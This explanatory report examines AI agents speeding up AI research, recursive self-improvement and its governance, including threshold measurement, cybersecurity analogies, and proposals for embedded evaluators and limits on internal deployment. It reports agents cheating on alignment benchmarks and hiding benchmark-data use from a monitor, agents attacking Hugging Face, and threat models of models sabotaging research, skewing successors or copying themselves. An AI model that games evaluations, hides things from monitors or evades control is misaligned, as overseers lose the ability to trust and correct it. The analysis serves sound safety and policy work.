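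Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, and the computing cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

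### Evidence from later in 2026

OpenAI published similar figures in September. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the research staff. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The company said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

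AI agents still need a lot of supervision. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

In November OpenAI published another report, *Research acceleration* (2026), on the uneven abilities of its agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents were by then finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A company could therefore leave agents to monitor its experiments overnight but would still need engineers for some of its most important software.

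In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to criticise popular forecasts that extend the trend in the length of tasks models can complete in benchmark tests. At an 80 percent success rate, these methods predicted tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents could handle in its own research. For Google, the predictions were 41 times too long. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and found that the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. This is a strong objection to forecasts of how soon AI will do months of research unaided, but a weaker one to the claim that research is already speeding up, since an agent that needs help twice a day can still save its user hours.

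Outsiders can check a little of this because the code for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is public. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to make each change to that code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work. The estimates may be off, but if they are roughly right, an experienced engineer could not have done that much in a day without AI.

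More code and more experiments matter only if they lead to better models. On Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models' scores have risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models.

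A switch to a better method explains that pattern at least as well as a self-improvement loop does. If each model greatly sped up the development of the next, the index should curve upwards. But companies have relied heavily on agents for only about a year, and models developed with their help take time to build and test, so a curve might not be visible yet. Growth in computing power also makes it hard to tell how much of any gain came from AI's help.

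### Why the slowest step matters

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Writing code and analysing results take 80 of them, and AI makes that work ten times faster. The other 20 days go to choosing a direction, reviewing the work and waiting for experiments, which AI doesn't speed up. The 80 days become 8, so the project takes 28 days and is only about 3.6 times faster overall.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

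1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That work is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A company whose agents already do 80 percent of the work ten times faster gains fairly little from making them even faster. It gains more by getting them to help with another 15 percent.

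As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, so the company had Claude review code too. A check of past failures of its website, claude.ai, found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, so people still need to look for the rest.

### Whether the gains compound

Running a project 3.6 times faster is a large but single gain. People worry about recursive self-improvement because each model might speed up work on the next, so the gains would compound.

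In the hypothetical example below, a company takes 12 months to build a model, and using that model cuts the time needed to build the next one by a quarter. In the middle column, every later model also cuts the time by a quarter. In the last column, each cut is half as large as the one before, because the easy improvements run out.

| Model | Months to build if every cut is a quarter | Months to build if the cuts shrink |
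|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Sixth | 2.8 | 7.0 |

If the cuts never shrank, the company would fit an unlimited number of models into four years, which is impossible, so the cuts have to shrink eventually. If they do shrink, the company eventually builds a model about every seven months. But the two columns are identical up to the second model, so anyone watching the company at that point couldn't tell which one it was in.

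In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found much the same difficulty at a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants talked past each other because they pictured the course of automation differently. Some expected an explosion, as in the middle column, and others expected a fizzle or a lasting bottleneck. Another possibility was that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. Each side could explain away the other's evidence. For example, if a model can't operate a mouse, a sceptic sees a limit on its intelligence, while an optimist sees poor software that somebody will soon fix.

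The disagreement is mostly about three possible bottlenecks.

The first limit is computing power. Agents can think of a thousand experiments, but the company needs chips to run them. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as others disappear. Better code partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because if agents make experiments run twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many. How much this helps depends on how much waste is left in code that companies have been trying to make efficient for years.

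Slow experiments also limit AI self-improvement. If a full-size training run takes three months, a brilliant researcher waits as long for the result as a mediocre one. Researchers get around this by testing ideas on small models first, but some ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. Anthropic's agents had this problem in their research on supervision.

AI research also requires judgement about which ideas are worth the computing power. Anthropic argues that this judgement matters less than people think, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models may also learn judgement as they learn any other skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI predicted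 which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

Anthropic seems right that a company can make a lot of progress through incremental work. But if AI removes the other bottlenecks, judgement about which experiments to run will become more important, because choosing them will make up a larger share of the remaining work and a poor choice will waste more computing power.

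### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025.

They included academics, five of them doctoral students, and researchers at the leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many worried that it would speed up every other danger and leave governments and the public too little time to adapt.

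Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Doubts about *explosive* growth were much more common, coming up in 16 of the interviews. Interviewees mentioned computing power most often as a limit, and some thought good training data would run out. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student pointed out that nobody can reliably recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to have one.

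In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics saw more obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. They also worked for businesses that need to impress investors, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the results don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from 2026.

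Many participants expected companies to keep their strongest research models for *internal deployment*, meaning use inside the company. The paper's abstract puts the number at 17 of 25, but its detailed count is lower. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, half expected this and a fifth expected public release. Selling such a model helps competitors catch up. It also uses chips that could be used for research, and one participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Companies do need revenue, but they can sell a weaker version while keeping the best one.

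So far the record is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public despite its Critical rating for hacking, but the models that found weaknesses in encryption later that year were unreleased.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

Classic arguments about recursive self-improvement assume that a capable AI with almost any goal would try to improve itself, because greater ability helps with nearly everything. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such an AI would have good reasons not to. He uses words like "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

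People worry about building an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and he argues that an AI building a successor would face the same danger. Training the successor on the same objective wouldn't solve this, because models can learn goals that differ from the ones they were trained on. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required keys. When they then gave it more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A successor could learn a wrong goal that differs from its predecessor's and compete with it for resources.

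Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it wants. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest and controlling the successor's goals is hardest. If he is right, an AI would understand the risk before it could do anything about it, and would stop. He predicts progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way."

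That condition is the main obstacle to applying his argument to the present. Salib excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, and companies in 2026 are using AI largely in that way. Anthropic can use Claude to help train a successor whether or not Claude wants one. A model that did object might sabotage the research, which Salib considers possible and which would itself be a serious safety problem. His argument is more relevant to full recursive self-improvement, where no person decides whether to train the successor.

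### Setting a threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds for AI self-improvement partly by comparing AI with staff and partly by the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold for pace is a doubling, while OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up.

By Amdahl's law, a company would double its pace if AI made about 56 percent of the work ten times faster. To work at five times its original pace, it would need AI to speed up more than 80 percent of the work, however fast the AI was. A company could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's.

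It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up a company's progress because nobody knows how fast the company would have moved without it, and the company's supply of chips is growing at the same time. By the time several months of faster progress confirm that the company has met a threshold, it may already have built the models it was meant to prepare for. When Anthropic decided in November that it had met its threshold, it partly avoided this delay by counting models it expected to build, but outsiders can't easily check a company's forecast about itself.

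Benchmarks give earlier warning, but mostly for the easier work. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a research strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. A realistic benchmark for these would need a company's private code and records of past experiments, and if the company published them, future models might train on the answers.

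A more basic problem, according to one of Field's participants, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A company can measure a score on a coding test exactly, but the score may have little to do with runaway progress. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but people could argue for months over whether a particular system counts.

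Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, including how a company divides its research spending between staff and computing, how researchers spend their time, which important decisions involve AI, and how often AI systems subvert their controls. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so companies might give it only to auditors or government officials.

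OpenAI says that it and its competitors should have to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement in public. For now, each company chooses which figures to publish.

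## Where cybersecurity practice fails against self-improvement

The answers to the five questions from the opening section were all yes, or nearly yes, for the missing check in the clinics' software, but most are no for AI self-improvement. There is a serious objection to each no, though, and some security practices work whatever the answers are.

### Nothing definite to report

The patient could say which check was missing and how to reproduce the fault. A researcher who worries about self-improvement at her company has nothing comparable to put in a report. The company's agents write good code, run experiments overnight and find cheaper ways to train models, all of which the company wanted. The danger would come from many such gains adding up, so she can't point to any one of them as the flaw.

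The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announces a project to work out how to govern recursive self-improvement. The think tank expects self-improvement to come from compounding improvements in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. It knows of no agreed signals for when developers should watch more closely or pause. Gradual improvement is also a problem for incident reporting. California's 15-day limit starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a small month-to-month increase in the speed of research doesn't count as one.

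A detailed report might also do harm. In autumn 2026 METR, with access to a lot of private data, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That seems a fair reason, because details of how one company made its research faster mainly help other companies do the same, whereas details of a vulnerability help whoever has to repair it.

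Even people who agree that self-improvement is dangerous have trouble saying what the danger is. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a FAR.AI workshop in October where his group had to list concrete conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with self-improvement. They filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from reducing software vulnerabilities to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

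He thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. In the first, a stronger version of today's AI hacks and proves theorems more easily but stays mostly inside computers. In the second, AI runs factories and robots, for reasons people can still follow. In the third, AI understands the world in a way people can't grasp at all. Repairing software would help a great deal with the first outcome and very little with the third.

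The best reply is that developers can look for flaws in the models that do the research, rather than in self-improvement as a whole. Some of these flaws are fairly definite. OpenAI traced part of its agents' behaviour at Hugging Face to a training run that had rewarded cheating, and developers can test how often a model cheats or deceives. Faster research would be much less frightening if the models doing it had no such flaws.

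### Alignment research as the patch

Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, would then be like writing patches. AI can already do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open-weight model with it, got a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved every one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read their code before it ran.

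The best method reduced the failure in all ten cases. It also worked on a benchmark the agents had not known about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to think of methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not fair, because the researchers got one try and the agents' result is the best of about 150. But an agent cost $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many more tries with agents.

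The study also found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data from the monitor.

This is good evidence that a developer can patch a failure once somebody has described it and built a test for it. Finding failures nobody has described is harder, much as zero-days are harder to deal with than known flaws. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important judgements in alignment are of this harder kind. Nobody can safely test a very capable model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much the results prove about the next model.

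People are bad at this kind of judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, expect AI agents doing research to make errors that are harder to catch, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training rewards agents for research that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Some won't look like human mistakes. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And because copies of a model tend to share mistakes, ten reassuring studies by copies of the same model may provide little more evidence than one.

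The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have benchmarks, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had explained why the rest is dangerous to automate. Neither paper offers a way to know that the list of failures is complete. Conitzer adds that if AI takes over all alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment work people do, and they have to get it right. He calls this plan a "Hail Mary" but would rather have it than nothing.

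### What outsiders would do with a head start

Glasswing's partners used their early access to look for flaws in their own software. But if a careful company automated AI research six months before its rivals, hospitals and banks would have no patches to install in that time. The company could give some trusted organisations early access to its research model, but the model would be best at AI research, so this would mostly speed up AI research at more organisations.

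The strongest argument for the company having a lead is that it could use the extra time itself. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for three months to test its models and still be in front. It can also use those models to repair other people's software or develop treatments before anyone less careful has similar models. But it would have to know how far ahead it is and be willing to give up part of an advantage it may never regain.

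An AI developer that sees a competitor pulling ahead will probably work faster. Criminals don't react this way when defenders get a head start, because they already break into computers as fast as they can. Some people at Conitzer's workshop described the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each developer does better by starting. Others rejected the description.

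Invented numbers show what the disagreement depends on. Higher is better for the developer that is choosing.

| The developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Go ahead, expecting to control the result | 4 | 1 |
| Go ahead, expecting that it may lose control | 2 | 1 |

A developer that expects to control the result should go ahead whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival goes ahead. If both developers reason this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. A developer that fears losing control should go ahead only if its rival does, so two such developers can both hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

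In the second situation, convincing evidence of the danger and a way to check on rivals would help more than a lead. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) argues that such checks are possible in principle, for example to confirm that a rival has stopped a training run. The equipment to do this at scale doesn't exist yet, and Field wants the US government to pay for developing it.

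### Withholding a model leaves the danger in place

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it denied access to most of the people who would have used the model to break into computers. But if a company withholds a model that is good at AI research, its own staff still have access, and they are the people who can do the most with it.

To find out what an ordinary user could do, Conitzer asked a commercial model to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did the whole job after one short prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several. The result was still poor because he had very little computing power. The company that made the commercial model has enormous computing power, and probably a better model that it hasn't released.

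One company made the clinics' software, the clinics used it, and the danger came from thieves. With self-improvement, the developer makes the model and is its main user, and the danger arises within the developer, so restricting outside access doesn't remove that danger.

Several government measures have the same gap. The review in the June executive order comes before a release, so it can't delay a company that never releases its model. Export controls can keep a model from foreigners, but they don't limit what its owner does with it at home. California requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law doesn't specify what developers must reveal about the models themselves.

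A company may also profit from keeping a model secret. Philip Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, gave a good reason to believe Anthropic's warnings about Mythos: a company that has spent over a billion dollars on training gives up a lot of money by not selling the result. This reasoning works for a hacking model. But a model that speeds up research may be worth more to its owner if nobody else has it, and Field calls the point where this happens an "incentive flip". Past that point, outsiders can't take a company's decision to withhold a model as a sign of caution, because a reckless company would withhold it too.

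Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected something like this well before Mythos. They thought companies would cut back on outside release to gain an advantage, and that the leading companies would be best able to extend their lead. Besides the need for revenue, Field's interviewees named some pressures in the opposite direction, such as staff leaks and a culture of boasting.

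A good reply to all this is that a danger inside a few companies is much easier to watch than one spread among millions of users. Nobody can inspect everyone who has downloaded an open-weight hacking model, but frontier research happens at a handful of companies with known addresses, huge data centres and records of what their agents did. This is probably the best reason to keep research models restricted. But it only works if outsiders are allowed to inspect the companies, and restricting a model doesn't give them that access.

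### When 90 days contain a year of progress

Google Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, and the flaw stays the same during that time. Outside testers might likewise get 90 days to examine a new AI model while the company uses it for research. If AI has made that research faster, the company gets further in those 90 days than it used to.

The amount of progress in a period is the number of days multiplied by the average pace, measured relative to the earlier pace. At four times the earlier pace, 90 days bring as much progress as 360 days did before. If the pace rises steadily from one to four times the earlier pace, the average is 2.5, and 90 days bring as much progress as 225 days did before. These figures are only illustrative.

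| Pace during the 90 days | Days of earlier progress they contain |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90 |
| Rises steadily from one to two times | 135 |
| Twice as fast | 180 |
| Rises steadily from one to four times | 225 |
| Four times as fast | 360 |

In the last row, the testers work as well as ever, but by the time they finish, the company is working on something that would once have been a year away. They would have to finish in about 22 days to be no further behind than before. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in late November, gives a similar warning that progress could move faster than the work of measuring models, assessing their risks and testing safeguards.

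AI can speed up the testers as well. If it makes them twice as fast while research goes four times as fast, they fall behind by a factor of two instead of four. But AI doesn't much shorten a public consultation, or the month a hospital takes to install a patch. A waiting period slows the research itself if it also keeps the company's own researchers off the model.

Progress may never reach four times the earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On those figures, Anthropic made as much progress in 90 days as it would have made in about 117 to 270 days at the earlier pace.

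Optimists hope that bottlenecks will keep the pace near this level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the main ones mathematically. A better AI makes research more productive, but only after a delay, and some of the gain is lost in testing, training and deployment. If the delays and losses are large enough, the feedback loop adds to progress without accelerating out of control.

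Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how strong these brakes already are. She works at METR but did not contribute to its report. Progress comes from more chips and better methods. If each supplies half, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Because the estimates are uncertain, she allows for a range of two to three times.

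Better methods take both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that AI has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to double the company's progress. The staff informally estimated about twelve times.

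Both sides can use this result. If a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity only doubled the pace, other factors are strongly limiting progress. But the pace did double, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep drop in returns that would stop it from rising further. Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly and that simply extending the trend would give superintelligence within a year. Some claims go far beyond the evidence. A Future of Life Institute official quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement said that self-improvement will compress years of development into days. Fitting two years into a week would take about 100 times the old pace.

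In a September note, Narayanan put his hopes in a different bottleneck, the need for people. He expects companies to hand over to AI any work they understand well enough to specify, while people keep doing the tasks in between that nobody can quite write down. He thinks this is also good for safety because it leaves people enough points at which to intervene. But the need for people is a less dependable bottleneck than a shortage of chips, because a company can decide to remove them. If research goes better without people checking it, a company in a race will be tempted to stop checking. Narayanan does see a danger here, and would have governments regulate a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successor. He thinks this is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

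### Errors that may be impossible to undo

The hospitals that WannaCry hit lost thousands of appointments, but could restore their computers and install the patch afterwards. Most fields of science also recover from mistakes, because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on catching their mistakes this way. If they wrongly conclude that a very capable model is safe, they may see no clear sign of the mistake until the model causes harm.

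Self-improvement makes recovery harder still, because each model helps to make the next one. A model may write training data for its successor, change the training code and design the tests the successor has to pass. After a break-in, a company restores its systems from a backup made before the intruder arrived. A developer that found a hidden fault in its newest model would have to work out which earlier model the fault came from, and might have to do so without the agents that do most of its research, since they could have the same fault. If the model had copied itself to computers elsewhere, going back to an old version would not remove those copies.

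Faster progress also means more chances to pass a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose each safety assessment has a 2 percent chance of this error. A company that builds one new model a year then has a 2 percent chance of making the error in a given year. If it builds four, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is nearly 8 percent.

Nobody knows whether the true figure is anywhere near 2 percent. Cyber insurers have records of thousands of past attacks, and VulnCheck can count how many known flaws criminals have used. Those records cover people attacking software and include no case of an AI that designed its own successor, so we can't use them to estimate how often that goes wrong. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises an essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection to estimates of AI risk generally, contrasting those estimates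 with the data insurers use to set prices.

A good record so far would also be weak evidence of safety. Ten generations of models without a disaster are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a disaster risk of up to 26 percent per generation. Applying that figure to the eleventh generation assumes that it resembles the first ten, which is what people disagree about.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should gather evidence and make society more resilient rather than base policy on such probabilities. The advice is good, but it doesn't imply that the risk is low, because without data no one can rule out either a small risk or a large one.

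### Whether harm will show itself early

Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful. They expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while it is still fairly harmless, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They point to OpenAI's rogue agents, which caused a fierce public reaction despite doing relatively little harm. If later failures also start small, companies and governments will get more warnings and can respond to each.

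Kapoor and Narayanan would respond with specific defences. In their view, many people in AI safety treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume an endless list of things it might do. Kapoor and Narayanan would write out that list, starting with hacking, since agents can do it from start to finish without a person. Biological weapons and military AI need their own defences.

This fits self-improvement surprisingly well. If self-improvement mainly speeds up other threats, as many of Field's interviewees feared, well-patched software and a good system for spotting new diseases would help whether the threat came from a criminal, a government or a model. People can start building these defences without predicting how self-improvement will go. But they take years to build, and they don't cover Conitzer's last outcome, where people couldn't write the list.

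Fox objects to the continuity hypothesis by pointing to what he calls a "threshold effect". AI models' hacking ability grew for years, and until Mythos people could reasonably say there was no evidence of real-world impact. He suggests that the next such surprise might come in a field where the damage is harder to repair.

Mythos doesn't clearly support either side, because the ability appeared before any disaster and its developer held the model back. A better objection may be that an early warning helps only if somebody sees it. Hugging Face found intruders in its own systems, but if a model slightly skewed the research that went into its successor, no outside victim would notice, and the only evidence would be in the developer's own records.

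### Cyber risk isn't always tidy

The clinic flaw is an easy case, and many cybersecurity problems are harder. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about sixty common factory passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device was often reinfected within minutes. Many owners didn't know their camera was attacking anyone, and some devices could not practically be updated.

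AI could make such programs harder to stop. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments in which cheap TV boxes ran capable AI models. Anthropic's security testers think small models may soon be able to spread across badly secured devices by themselves. No developer could cut off a program that carries its own model, and the program's owner might not be able to recall it either.

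So the answer to the second and third questions is sometimes no in cybersecurity too. When defenders can't patch a device, they limit what it can reach. An internet provider can block its traffic, or a hospital can put old scanners on a separate network from patient records. This works even if nobody finds the flaw or writes a patch, and a company can limit its own AI agents' access in the same way.

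### Practices that still work

Protecting model weights matters at least as much for self-improvement as for hacking capabilities. Someone who stole a strong research model and had the chips to run it could start a second self-improvement programme without the original developer's precautions. Good security keeps a rival from getting around a pause by stealing the model, but it doesn't restrict the developer's own use of it.

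Stix and colleagues have the most detailed proposal for that internal use. They would give staff tiered access based on what their work requires. One new body would supervise the company's day-to-day use of its models, and a separate board would oversee larger decisions. The company would document a model's abilities and safeguards before staff started using it, and share this with selected government agencies. The proposal is based partly on the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators already look at what happens before a product reaches the market.

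Agents need limits too. An agent that tests training methods doesn't need to be able to edit the program that monitors it, or to start a large training run without approval. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why checking at a single point isn't enough. An agent may call on other AI systems, change code that those systems depend on, and start a training run that alters later models. A reviewer could reasonably approve each step and still miss their combined effect.

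Logs help with this if somebody reads them. They should record which model wrote each piece of training data and each change to the training code, so that a developer who finds a fault has some chance of tracing it to the model it came from and knowing which older version to return to.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Conitzer compares it to a judge's bail decision after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. Judges tend to go along with such labels, even though they know their field and the programs are simple. An engineer would find it much harder than a judge does to overrule a model that is better at the research and can produce a good argument for continuing.

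Outside audit may be the most valuable of these practices, because it directly addresses the problem that only the developer can see what is happening. It has already had some effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and found that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. Among other problems, the argument relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence.

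The next review was more favorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have inferred this from Anthropic's public report, and a company has little reason to disclose it voluntarily.

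As at OpenAI, METR worked by invitation and the company could redact anything that wasn't public, so readers must take a lot on trust. Salvaggio (2026) is sceptical for this reason in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry, and that its finding of faster progress appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR's criticism in May makes it hard to dismiss as a mouthpiece, but an auditor with the legal powers of a plane-crash investigator would be easier to trust.

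## Limits on how developers use their own models

METR could study Anthropic's research only because the company invited it, and could publish only what the company allowed. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, as banks do for their supervisors. Other proposals followed that autumn to limit developers' use of their own models, which rules about public release don't cover.

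### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was his alarm at the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

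Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers now have plenty to study in current models, and he believes one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Many requests for a head start don't include a plan like this for using the time.

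In the first step of his plan, developers would let evaluators in. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and a limit on speed. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor. The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also wants auditors to stage cyberattacks on developers to test how well they protect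 their model weights, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

Amodei himself names banking as the precedent for evaluators. The other precedents in this table are looser matches.

| Measure | Closest precedent | What Anthropic had done by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Bank supervision | Given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access |
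| Protection of model weights, tested by simulated attacks | Penetration testing and least privilege | Put its most sensitive models on restricted computers and fixed over 18,000 security issues |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | Staged release | Adopted 14 days as an experiment |
| No training past a threshold without matching safeguards | Safety cases in energy and aviation | Delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks |
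| Agreements with rival countries, and checks on them | Arms control | Nothing it could do alone |

### Evaluators who stay

American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and can demand changes. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, had six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI decided which weeks they could look at.

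Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026) welcomed this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

Amodei wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Their access to training is probably the most valuable part, because someone who sees only the finished model may have trouble working out where a habit like cheating came from. OpenAI's training, for example, had rewarded some of the cheating that later appeared at Hugging Face.

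Banking also shows that access isn't enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had seen many of its problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Examiners can also grow too friendly with people they see every day, which is one reason regulators rotate examiners.

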